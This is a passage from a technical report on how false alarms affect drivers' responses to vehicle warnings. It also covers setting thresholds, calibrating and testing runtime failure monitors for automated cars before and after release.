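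Song and Wolfe found in their own experiments that the benefit of a warning can disappear. They showed people short dashcam clips and asked them to find the hazard as fast as possible. In the first experiment, with 46 drivers, every clip contained a hazard. Three quick beeps half a second beforehand helped people find it about 0.4 seconds sooner, and accuracy fell by only about 3%.

The second experiment used 48 other drivers, and half of its clips were harmless. The beeps were false 20% of the time for one group and 50% of the time for the other. This time the beeps didn't change how fast or how accurately people detected hazards, even in the group with fewer false beeps. A Bayesian analysis found the results 12 to 19 times more likely if the beeps had no effect than if they had one.

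The beeps had little room to help because people found about 93% of the hazards anyway. They might have helped tired or distracted drivers more. Adding the harmless clips also meant that viewers no longer knew a hazard was coming, and typical response times rose from about 0.3 to 1.7 seconds. False alarms may therefore not be the only reason the beeps stopped helping.

### Switching the warnings off

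Bauder and colleagues tested 32 drivers in a simulator, using Volkswagen's real sounds and images for warnings that one car sends to another. While the drivers followed a slower car, they got a false warning that it was braking hard. Most took their foot off the accelerator and waited, and two braked. Just over half said afterwards that they would switch the system off if it often gave false warnings.

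It's easy to say this in a questionnaire, and the question didn't define "often". Drivers may also tolerate more false warnings than they expect to, or never find the menu for switching the system off. Only records from everyday driving could show how many false warnings drivers accept before they switch a system off.

Field results suggest what a tolerable system might look like. Lees and Lee cite a test in which 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with collision warnings switched on. They got about one warning and 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles. Song and Wolfe cite studies of police-reported collisions in which forward collision warning reduced crash rates, which would be unlikely if drivers ignored or disabled it. They also cite an on-road study in which drivers with such warnings reacted faster when the gap to the car in front shortened, but tended to follow more closely.

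At 60 mph, 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles is about one every 3.7 hours. SelfOracle at its stricter setting would give one every 25 minutes on a sunny, familiar road, roughly nine times as often. So even though drivers benefit from existing collision warnings, they might not tolerate a monitor with that many false alarms.

### When distrust helps

Fu and colleagues (2019) compared collision avoidance systems that worked perfectly, missed hazards or were oversensitive. As Song and Wolfe describe the result, drivers who had experienced false alarms did better than drivers whose system had worked perfectly when the system later missed a critical hazard. The first group had stopped depending on the system, so they were less misled when it gave no warning.

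This is consistent with the cry-wolf effect, since it reflects the same loss of confidence, measured when trusting the system was a mistake. In the drone experiment, pilots with a false-alarm-prone system also looked at their gauges more than pilots with a perfect one. Bauder and colleagues describe a related result from a study of 40 people, in which earlier warnings made drivers less aware of what was happening during normal driving, when there was no warning, because they relied on the system to tell them.

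It would be perverse to add false alarms to keep drivers alert, but the result means that an experiment can make the same system look harmful or helpful depending on whether the last hazard comes with a warning. Drivers who distrust the system are likely to respond slowly to a warning, but they may be the only ones looking for a hazard when no warning comes.

### Braking at a false warning

A driver can also make the opposite mistake and react to a false warning because warnings are usually right. Meng, Gray and colleagues (2015) measured this incidentally in *Dynamic Vibrotactile Signals for Forward Collision Avoidance Warning Systems*. Sixteen drivers sat in a dark booth with a steering wheel and pedals and followed an on-screen ball that represented the car ahead. They had to brake when the ball suddenly grew. A vibration on the hands and waist usually warned them, and eight out of nine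 warnings were correct.

The warnings cut the average braking time from 1.13 seconds to about 0.9. But people also braked at 28% to 33% of the false warnings, depending on which way the vibration travelled. The exact percentages don't mean much, because each person felt only nine false warnings and sat at a desk watching a ball on a screen, which is very different from driving on a motorway. The instruction to brake as fast as possible also discouraged people from checking whether a warning was real.

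However, high precision can't be the only reason for needless reactions, because Cummings and colleagues found that they were more common when precision was low. Their drivers reacted needlessly to under 2% of the false warnings when three quarters of all warnings were correct, and to 39% when only a quarter were. The researchers suggest that drivers reacted as a precaution, since there was no penalty for reacting to a false alarm. That is plausible, but it was equally true in both drives, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

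What the driver can see and do in the time available may matter more. Only two of 32 people braked in the test by Bauder and colleagues, where drivers had no other task and could clearly see the car that was supposedly braking. Drivers in the experiment by Cummings and colleagues kept looking down to do sums. Meng and colleagues also made drivers turn their heads away in most trials, and the ball reached full size in only a second, so anyone who checked before braking would have braked late.

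Needless braking matters more as precision falls. If a monitor gave 36 false warnings for each correct one, and drivers braked at 30% of them, they would brake needlessly about 11 times for each correct warning, sometimes in front of other traffic. Drivers would probably brake less and less often as the false warnings continued. This cry-wolf effect would reduce the risk to the car behind but also make the correct warning less useful.

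### Why the studies disagree

The table sets some of the main experiments side by side.

| Experiment | Driving | False warnings per driver | Share of warnings that were false | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayoub and colleagues | Automated | 4 | 50% | Little change in trust |
| Sheng and colleagues | Automated | 8, over 16 drives | 20% in drives that had one | Little change in trust |
| Weibull and colleagues | Manual, with cruise control | 1 | 33% | Slow response if the false alert came first |
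| Lees and Lee | Manual | 12 | 71% | Less trust and compliance |
| Cummings and colleagues | Manual | 8 and 24 | 25% and 75% | Slower only for vehicles from behind, more needless reactions |
| Song and Wolfe | Watching clips | 20 or 50 | 20% or 50% | No benefit from warnings |

The share of false warnings doesn't explain the pattern by itself. Trust hardly fell when half of the takeover requests were false, yet beeps that were false only 20% of the time didn't help people watching dashcam clips. Weibull and colleagues cite two collision-warning experiments in which drivers were affected when most alarms were false but not when only a few were. The dashcam result doesn't fit that finding either, because most of the beeps were correct.

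The share of false alerts a driver has experienced *so far* explains the results somewhat better. People whose first emergency alert was false had a share of 100%, and they responded slowly to the next one. By the last alert, the share was 50% for everyone and the difference in response had disappeared. Ayoub and colleagues always made the first takeover request true, which may have given drivers some confidence before the false requests began. But two thirds of the requests had been false by the sixth, so trust should have dropped around then if the running share mattered a great deal. Averaging trust over the whole session could hide such a drop.

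Song and Wolfe suggest that the number of false alarms may matter more than the rate. They note that several simulator studies with mild results had eight or fewer false alarms per session, while their own participants heard at least 20. Their explanation fits the two automated-driving experiments, and it fits Lees and Lee if the threshold is below 12. It doesn't fit the emergency alerts, where one false alarm was enough to cause a long delay, unless first impressions work differently.

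The best-supported explanation is whether drivers can understand what caused a warning. Lees and Lee kept the number and share of needless warnings the same and changed only whether drivers could see a reason for them, and this alone reversed the result. Their finding also fits the air traffic controllers, who kept responding to true alerts although nearly half of all alerts were false. Song and Wolfe add that the difference depends partly on what the driver believes. In a continuous simulated drive, a driver who hears a false alarm may assume that a hazard was there and has passed, which is harder to believe after a two-second clip of an empty road.

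How easily the driver can check a warning also seems to matter. This would explain why unreliable alarms slowed responses only to vehicles coming from behind, and why the pilots in the drone experiment had trouble only when they were busy. But no driving experiment here varied the ease of checking on its own, so this is an interpretation of results collected for other purposes.

The experiments in the table can't support the conclusion that false alarms do less harm in automated cars than in manual ones, because the two automated experiments measured trust and the manual ones mostly measured behaviour. Lees and Lee found a loss of trust in manual driving, but their drivers heard more false alarms than those in the automated cars, and a larger share of their warnings were false. Takeovers in the automated cars might also have become slower even though the trust ratings barely changed. The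 warnings also differ in kind, since a driver can ignore a chime while driving but can't ignore a car that has stopped steering. Separating these explanations would require giving the same false warnings to drivers in both kinds of car and measuring the same responses.

Nearly all of these studies are limited by their short sessions. Most lasted between half an hour and an hour and a half, and people new to a system may be curious about it, patient with it or eager to please the researchers. Kazi, Stanton and colleagues ran a longer experiment, in which 15 people used adaptive cruise control in a simulator over ten days. The system worked reliably for some, half of the time for others and never for the rest. Trust rose over time in the reliable group, so a first-day rating would have understated it. However, the study tested cruise control rather than warnings, with very few people in each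 group, and ten days is still short compared with years of owning a car.

### From scripted warnings to a runtime monitor

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided in advance when each warning would sound and what hazard, if any, would be present. This is sensible for comparing groups, but it leaves out much of what makes a runtime monitor difficult to use day to day.

One difference is the share of false warnings, which is at most 75% in the table. If a car rarely fails, 97% or more of its monitor's warnings could easily be false. These results don't show whether drivers would respond to such warnings somewhat less or not at all. Extending a trend from 75% to 97% would be risky even if the studies agreed on the trend.

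Cummings and colleagues call the alarm rate in their experiment artificially high. It was for an ordinary collision warning, but it may be fairly realistic for an unfiltered monitor. Warnings came every 30 to 45 seconds, so in the drive with 24 false warnings, drivers heard false alarms at a rate of 60 to 90 an hour. SelfOracle at its looser setting would give about 55 an hour in normal conditions and 143 in added weather.

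Real false alarms would also come in bunches. A monitor that flags mist as unfamiliar may go off repeatedly for ten minutes and then stay quiet for a week, whereas researchers usually spread false warnings among true ones throughout a session. A driver in the mist would hear many false alarms in a row, with no correct one to restore confidence. The emergency-alert experiment suggests that drivers would respond worst to the next warning in this situation, although it tested only one false alert before the true one.

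Warnings also differ in what they tell the driver. Collision alarms and emergency alerts concern something definite that the driver can look for, but Bauder and colleagues tested a warning whose cause was out of sight. They placed a broken-down car behind a bend, visible only from 44 metres away, and warned half of the drivers 250 metres ahead. Almost 70% of the warned drivers braked at the warning, and they passed the car at an average of 49 km/h, compared with 81 km/h for the others. They didn't spend time searching the scenery for the cause, but they looked away from the road for longer, nearly always at the display.

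So drivers will slow down for a danger they can't see, at least the first time. But the display named the danger and gave its distance, and the car was there a few seconds later. A warning based on an unfamiliarity score can't name a danger, and usually none appears to confirm it. In the closest result on unspecific warnings, drivers tested by Cummings and colleagues responded just as fast to one general alarm (1.079 seconds) as to a different sound for each hazard (1.078 seconds). That is encouraging for a monitor that can only give a warning like "watch the road", but the general alarm worked because there was a hazard on the road to see.

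The participants' ages also matter. Ayoub, Sheng, Song and their colleagues tested people with average ages between about 20 and 23, many of them students. The drivers in the emergency-alert experiment were 53 on average, so its large effect is harder to attribute to students reacting to a new gadget. Weibull and colleagues cite research in which a high rate of false warnings affected older drivers less than younger ones.

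The finding most likely to carry over is that drivers forgive a needless warning if they can see what caused it. If it does, a driver in heavy rain may well accept a false alarm from a monitor of unfamiliar conditions, because the weather seems to explain it. On a dry, sunny road, SelfOracle's false alarms came from stretches that were rare in its training images, where a driver would see nothing unusual. The monitor gives far fewer false alarms in sunshine, but each one could do more to reduce the driver's willingness to respond.

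## Setting alert thresholds and testing the warnings before release

A false alarm usually does more harm when it interrupts a driver than when it briefly slows the car, so a threshold that suits one recipient will usually be wrong for the other. One monitor with a single score can still serve both if each response has its own threshold.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

The earlier comparison of costs used the monitor's overall precision. The same comparison gives a threshold for each response if it uses p, the probability that a misbehaviour is coming given the monitor's current score. Let C_miss be the harm from a misbehaviour that nobody responds to, and C_false the cost of responding to nothing. If the response always works, responding is cheaper when

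(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

or, after rearranging, when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a miss does 1,000 units of harm, a needless slowdown does 1 and a needless takeover request does 50. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The probability threshold for slowing the car is then 1/1,001, or about 0.001, and the threshold for a takeover request is 50/1,050, or about 0.048.

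A warning with a 2.7% chance of being correct, as in the earlier worked example, falls between the two thresholds, so it should slow the car without summoning the driver. The totals for 1,000 such warnings, 27 of them correct, show how much the choice matters.

| Response to all 1,000 warnings | Cost of misses | Cost of needless responses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27,000 | 0 | 27,000 |
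| Slow the car | 0 | 973 | 973 |
| Ask the driver to take over | 0 | 48,650 | 48,650 |

With these costs, asking the driver every time is almost twice as bad as ignoring every warning.

Real responses don't always work. If a response prevents only a share e of the harm, the rule becomes

p > C_false / (C_false + e × C_miss)

A driver who can prevent half of the harm should get a request only above a threshold of 0.091. If the car is already slowing, and slowing alone prevents 60% of the harm, the driver can prevent at most the other 40%, so the threshold rises to 0.111.

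The 2.7% is also an average, and the chance of being correct can vary a lot between warnings. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 warnings have scores just above the monitor's threshold and a 1% chance of being correct, while the other 100 have very high scores and an 18% chance. The average is still 2.7%, but only the 100 high-scoring warnings justify a takeover request. If the monitor outputs only "warning" or "no warning", its output can't be used to distinguish the two groups.

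### What the cost rule leaves out

The formula treats each warning as a separate event, but false alarms weaken drivers' later responses. A developer can allow for this by raising C_false. If the lasting damage from a false request were as harmful as the interruption itself, C_false would double to 100 and the threshold would rise from 0.048 to 0.091. How much to add probably depends on whether drivers can see what caused the warning, as in the experiment by Lees and Lee.

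The formula also needs a probability, and a monitor's score usually isn't one. SelfOracle's ε, for instance, doesn't measure how many of the warnings are correct. To turn scores into probabilities, a developer has to group recorded driving by score and count how often a misbehaviour followed in each group. A monitor is well calibrated if misbehaviours follow 5% of the time when it reports 5%. Calibration is hard to check at low probabilities, because at 0.1% a developer needs about 10,000 windows with similar scores to expect ten misbehaviours.

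Calibration in a simulator doesn't carry over to the road, because researchers arrange for simulated cars to fail often. In the junction tests by Cheng and colleagues, 15.3% of the frames came within three seconds of a collision. If the scores of safe and unsafe frames look the same on the road as in the simulator, the correction is

odds on the road = odds in the simulator × (road failure odds / simulator failure odds)

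Suppose a score corresponds to a 50% chance of a collision in the simulator, or odds of 1. The simulator's overall failure odds are 0.153/0.847, or about 0.18, so the score multiplies the odds by about 5.5. If only one frame in 10,000 on the road precedes a collision, the same multiplier gives a chance of about 0.06%. Under the illustrative costs, that is too low even to justify slowing the car, so a developer who relied on the simulator's 50% would summon the driver when a collision was very unlikely.

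A threshold can produce more or fewer false alarms than intended even when the setting stays the same. Cheng and colleagues chose their thresholds on one set of simulated drives and applied them unchanged to another set from the same simulator. Their published precision and recall imply that on the highway, the false-alarm rate per frame was about 7.0% for the 5% target and 1.9% for the 1% target. At the junction, both rates were slightly below target. The highway thresholds came from only 25 drives, so some deviation was likely, and weather and new roads would probably add more.

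### Five stages of response

A monitor with several thresholds, like the drone monitor by Duracz and colleagues, can start with a mild response and move to a stronger one as the evidence grows. The settings below are one example for a Level 3 car, based on the costs above.

| Stage | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | p passes 0.0002 in any frame | p falls |
| Drive cautiously | p stays above 0.001 for 0.2 seconds | p stays below 0.0005 for five seconds |
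| Advise the driver | p stays above 0.01 for one second | The driver looks up, or after ten seconds |
| Request a takeover | p stays above 0.048 for half a second and the driver has time to respond | The driver has taken over, or the car has stopped |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | The driver doesn't respond, or there was never time to ask | A check confirms that the cause has gone |

The car must be able to skip warning stages when a hazard is only seconds away. A Level 4 car doesn't need the advisory or the takeover request, and a Level 2 car instructs the driver to watch the road instead of issuing a takeover request.

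The waiting times in the second column are persistence rules, like the one in Argus. Cheng and colleagues compared warnings after one alarming frame with warnings after three in a row. The counts below are calculated from their published precision and recall.

| Setting | Collisions flagged: one frame | Three frames | Harmless runs with an alarm: one frame | Three frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 1% target | 21 of 25 | 16 of 25 | 30 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
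| Junction, 5% target | 98 of 99 | 91 of 99 | 26 of 33 | 18 of 33 |
| Junction, 1% target | 64 of 99 | 55 of 99 | 4 of 33 | 2 of 33 |

Persistence removed between about a third and a half of the false alarms in these settings, but it also removed the warnings for some of the collisions. Three frames last only 0.15 seconds, and images so close together contain nearly the same information, so a stray high score can easily persist through all three. A longer wait would filter out more false alarms but leave less lead time.

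The car also needs rules for resetting warnings. Mist can push a score back and forth across a threshold for ten minutes, so the car should give one advisory and then stay quiet about the same cause unless the probability reaches the next stage. A takeover request, however, should not clear just because the score falls. If it disappeared while the driver was reaching for the wheel, neither the driver nor anyone investigating afterwards could be sure who was driving.

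A non-urgent alert might also interfere with an urgent warning that follows it. NHTSA has studied this in two simulator experiments, one with attentive drivers and one with distracted drivers. Both varied the time between a non-urgent alert and a crash warning. A developer who adds non-urgent alerts should test them together with the urgent warnings, because two signals that work separately may not work in quick succession.

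### Alarms that show how probable the danger is

A likelihood alarm shows how probable the danger is, usually with colours. In theory this reduces the cry-wolf effect, because a yellow warning means only that there might be a problem, so people needn't treat it as a mistake when there isn't one.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested this with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant (*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*). The students did subtraction problems while an alarm system checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. After each alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, with no other information. A missed fault and a needless repair carried the same penalty, so the ideal threshold under the cost rule is 0.5.

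All three versions of the alarm raised 68 alerts and were equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones. They differed only in how many kinds of alert they used. The two right-hand columns are calculated from the response counts, assuming people couldn't tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour.

| Alerts and share correct | Alerts answered | Wrong decisions | Fewest possible |
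|---|---|---|---|
| Red only (43%) | 38 of 68 | 35 | 29 |
| Red (88%), yellow (29%) | 16 of 16, 12 of 52 | 22 | 17 |
| Red (88%), amber (50%), yellow (18%) | 16 of 16, 12 of 18, 1 of 34 | 18 | 17 |

Students who got only one kind of alert did worse than if they had ignored the alarm completely, while those who got three colours came close to the best possible result. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of missed faults didn't differ significantly between the groups, and in a car, missed hazards are the more serious error.

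Wiczorek and colleagues noticed another possible explanation. The students with three colours answered most red and amber alerts and almost no yellow ones, so they may have treated the system as an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold. In *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey then compared the likelihood alarms with that kind of alarm. When they counted the errors of the alarm and the person together, the alarm with the single high threshold led to the fewest missed events, even though by itself it missed more than the others did. People presumably made up for this by responding to more of its alerts.

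This is a good argument for giving a driver one reliable signal and letting the software handle the less probable warnings silently, but the evidence comes from people in a laboratory who were answering frequent alerts. In the chemical-plant experiment, nearly a third of the containers were faulty, whereas a driver may go months without a real emergency. Zirk and colleagues recommend a system with three kinds of alert as a compromise for designers who don't want the alarm itself to miss more events.

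The closest driving evidence comes from Lee, Hoffman and Hayes, in *Collision Warning Design to Mitigate Driver Distraction*. Forty people followed a car in a simulator at 55 mph while using a voice-controlled email system. Half of them had a graded warning, which grew stronger as the danger increased. The others had a single-stage warning that sounded only when the car ahead braked severely. At the end, the car ahead braked severely and everyone had to brake. Three drivers with graded warnings and seven with single-stage warnings crashed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

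Drivers with graded warnings also responded inappropriately to fewer nuisance alarms, and in a second experiment people trusted graded warnings more. This is encouraging because the graded system gave each driver 21 warnings, compared with three from the single-stage system, and the researchers saw no sign that people had stopped paying attention to it. But some of the benefit may come from timing, because the graded warning gave an earlier sign of the severe event. The grades also showed how serious the danger was, not how likely the warning was to be correct. In most of the nuisance alarms the car ahead actually braked, so drivers could see the cause.

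### Choosing a limit for nuisance alarms

A single limit on nuisance alarms is unlikely to suit every system, as design research on ordinary collision warnings shows. In simulator tests by NHTSA, an early rear-end warning reduced collisions by 80.7% compared with no warning, while a late one reduced them by 50.0%. NHTSA offers these results to help weigh a warning's settings against its rate of nuisance alarms. An earlier warning leaves more time to brake, but it also sounds in more situations that would have resolved without it. A strict limit on nuisance alarms could therefore lead to more deaths if it forced designers to warn late.

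Another approach is to adapt the alert threshold to the driver. The Volpe Center, part of the US transport department, describes collision and lane-departure warnings that depend on where the driver is looking. They can be dropped when the driver is already watching the road, or given earlier when the driver isn't. This suits a warning about the car in front better than one about unfamiliar conditions, because a driver who is looking straight ahead may not know that the steering network is performing poorly.

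A developer still has to choose an acceptable rate of false alarms. In the field test mentioned earlier, drivers got about one false collision warning every 3.7 hours, but a takeover request is much more disruptive than a chime. One false request per 100 hours, or about one every three months for somebody who drives an hour a day, seems a reasonable starting point, though this is a judgement. That target would be very demanding for current monitors. For example, SelfOracle at its stricter setting would give about 240 false alarms in 100 hours of sunny, familiar driving.

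### Counting false alarms in ordinary driving

Testing should start with false alarms, because the acceptable false-alarm rate determines the threshold for all later tests. A developer can run the monitor silently in cars with ordinary drivers and record each warning it would have given. The driving has to include the places and weather in which customers will use the car, because 100 hours of driving in sunshine can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate in mist. The developer should report both the number of individual false alarms and the number of episodes in which they occur, since one patch of fog could produce 200 alarms in a single episode.

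Showing that false alarms are rare takes a lot of driving. If they occur independently at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of getting none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

To claim with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below λ per hour, a developer needs the chance of seeing no false alarms in T hours at that rate to be no more than 5%, which requires λT to be at least 3.0. For a rate of one per 100 hours, λ is 0.01, so the test needs 300 hours without a false alarm. If one occurs, the total rises to about 474 hours, and if two occur, to about 630.

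A monitor needs to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. Even one with a true rate of one false alarm per 1,000 hours would have about a one in four chance of giving at least one false alarm during a 300-hour test. The calculation also assumes that alarms are independent, but real alarms come in bunches, so 300 hours spread over many roads, seasons and drivers give much better evidence than 300 hours on one commute. The count has to start again after any change to the driving software, the monitor or the threshold.

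### Measuring detection at that rate

The next test measures recall at the threshold set in the false-alarm test. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar measurement in *BATON*. They collected recordings of everyday driving in Level 2 cars and trained models to predict whether the driver would take back control within the next three seconds. Besides the usual summary scores, they reported how many takeovers the models caught within a set limit of false alarms per hour.

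| Information available to the model | 0.5 false alarms an hour | 1 an hour | 2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the driver's steering and pedal inputs | 27% | 28% | 32% |
| Leaves them out and stops at least a second before the driver acts | 1% | 2% | 2% |

At one false alarm an hour, the best model detected 28% of takeover onsets. Allowing 2 false alarms an hour instead of 0.5 raised detection by only about five percentage points. Reporting detection at set false-alarm rates makes it easier to see what a user would get than a single summary score does.

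These figures concern driver takeovers and don't measure how well a monitor predicts system failures. Drivers started at least 92.5% of the takeovers themselves, and they may do so for ordinary reasons such as leaving the motorway. The fall from 28% to 2% also shows that a test can overstate a model's predictive ability. With the pedals and steering visible, the model was mostly recognising takeovers that had already begun. A runtime monitor's score could be inflated in the same way if it "predicts" a road departure when the car's wheels are already on the verge, so its test should exclude data from after the failure has started.

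The budget is less strict than it seems for two reasons. First, Wang and colleagues set each threshold on the test drives themselves, so the models met the budget exactly, whereas a carmaker has to choose the threshold in advance. Second, the test covered only 16.1 hours of driving. Even a test of that length with no false alarms would support a claim of fewer than one per five hours or so, not one per 100 hours.

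Real failures should be too rare to supply enough test cases, so most will have to come from simulators and test tracks. They should include failures in familiar conditions as well as in bad weather. Small samples also limit what the test can show. EvoEye flagged all 25 highway collisions at its looser setting, but a monitor with a true recall of 89% would still flag all 25 about one time in 20.

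### Reporting lead times

Reporting the share of failures that the monitor caught at least one, two, four and ten seconds ahead is more useful than reporting a median lead time, which doesn't show how many warnings came too late. A designer can then find the figure for each recipient. The best takeover model in the BATON tests caught 28% of takeovers at one false alarm an hour, but only 24% at least two seconds ahead and 12% at least three seconds ahead. Its recall would be zero for a recipient who needs ten seconds, because nobody trained it to predict takeovers that far ahead.

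A warning should count only if it falls within a time window chosen before the test. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a rule-based monitor seemed to detect three of the 25 highway collisions, but all of its alarms came on frames that were still safe. It had probably gone off for unrelated reasons in drives that happened to end in a crash.

### Letting the car respond

The tests so far can use recorded driving, but they don't show whether a warning makes the car safer. To find out, the developer has to let the software act on the warnings, first in a simulator and then on a test track. The developer should record whether the car avoided the failure after a correct warning and, if not, how fast it was going on impact. False warnings should be tested too, by measuring how much the car slowed, how close the vehicle behind came and how long the car took to return to normal.

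A good comparison would include a third car that gives random warnings as often as the real monitor does. Any car that keeps slowing down will crash less often or less severely, even if its warnings are meaningless. If the real monitor does no better than the random one, the carmaker could get the same safety by lowering the speed limit in the software.

The developer also has to test combinations, such as a second warning during recovery from the first, or a false alarm while the backup controller is driving. Responses that are safe on their own may still cause trouble if the car switches between them.

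### Testing drivers who have lived with the monitor

The last test before release should be with human drivers, because it uses the false-alarm rate, the lead times and how much the false alarms bunch together, all measured in earlier tests. Before drivers face a real hazard, they should experience false alarms in the pattern the monitor produces, perhaps 20 in one foggy hour and then none for a week.

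A few long sessions might be enough to test a monitor that gives a false alarm every 25 minutes. If it gave one every 100 hours, most drivers would hear none in a laboratory, so the developer would have to lend people cars for months and then test the dangerous situations in a simulator. Fitting the false alarms into an afternoon would test a different experience, because drivers would hear them far more often than they would on the road.

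Some drivers should then face a hazard with a warning and others a hazard that the monitor misses, because distrust of the monitor can affect drivers differently in the two cases. The test should record when drivers look up, when they act and when the car is stable again, along with needless braking and attempts to switch the warnings off. It should also include realistic noise, because NHTSA found in real driving that loud surroundings can make it much harder to hear a signal, judge its urgency and understand it. Heavy rain, for example, is noisy and also likely to trigger a monitor that warns of unfamiliar conditions.

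A test that compares crash rates between warnings needs more people than most experiments have used. In the study by Lee and colleagues, 35% of drivers crashed with one kind of warning and 15% with the other, but with only 20 people in each group, the difference could have been due to chance. An experiment would need about 70 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

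### Signs of failure in service

Testing ends with release, but drivers, roads and software keep changing. A fleet gives a carmaker far more data than any test. If 10,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, one false request per 100 hours would still mean about 100 a day, enough to show patterns quickly. The following signs deserve attention:

- **Ignored requests.** More takeover requests run out of time, or drivers take longer to respond than they did in their first weeks with the car.
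- **Disabled warnings.** Owners switch off the advisories, turn down the volume or stop using the automation in certain weather.
- **Clusters at one place.** Many cars raise alarms at the same bridge or tunnel, where other evidence shows that they drive normally.
- **Needless reactions.** Drivers brake hard or swerve after warnings when the recordings show no hazard.
- **Silence before trouble.** Crashes, near misses or sudden driver interventions happen without a warning.
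- **A change in the rate.** Alarms become much more or less frequent after a software update or at the start of winter.

Drivers may ignore a warning because they don't feel they need help, rather than because they have lost trust in it. Christina Kass ran four simulator studies of such alarms, which were correct according to the algorithm but drew little or no response. The carmaker has to check the recordings to see whether the driver had already dealt with the hazard. If so, the warning was unnecessary and should come later or not at all, but if the driver was looking at a phone, the problem is much more serious.

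When alarms cluster at one place, there is often a simpler remedy. The scene may be rare in the monitor's training images. If so, retraining on harmless drives through it could stop the alarms. Stocco and Tonella advise against reacting to every short-term change, but recommend updating as soon as possible after a permanent one. The retrained monitor needs a new threshold and a repeat of the earlier tests.

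When the driving software repeatedly breaks safety requirements in new conditions, Stocco and Tonella say the developer should take it out of use, then retrain and test it offline. Retraining the monitor instead would be wrong, because the driving software itself is failing. For a carmaker, taking the software out of use could mean blocking the automated feature in heavy snow, or on one stretch of road, until the new version passes its tests.
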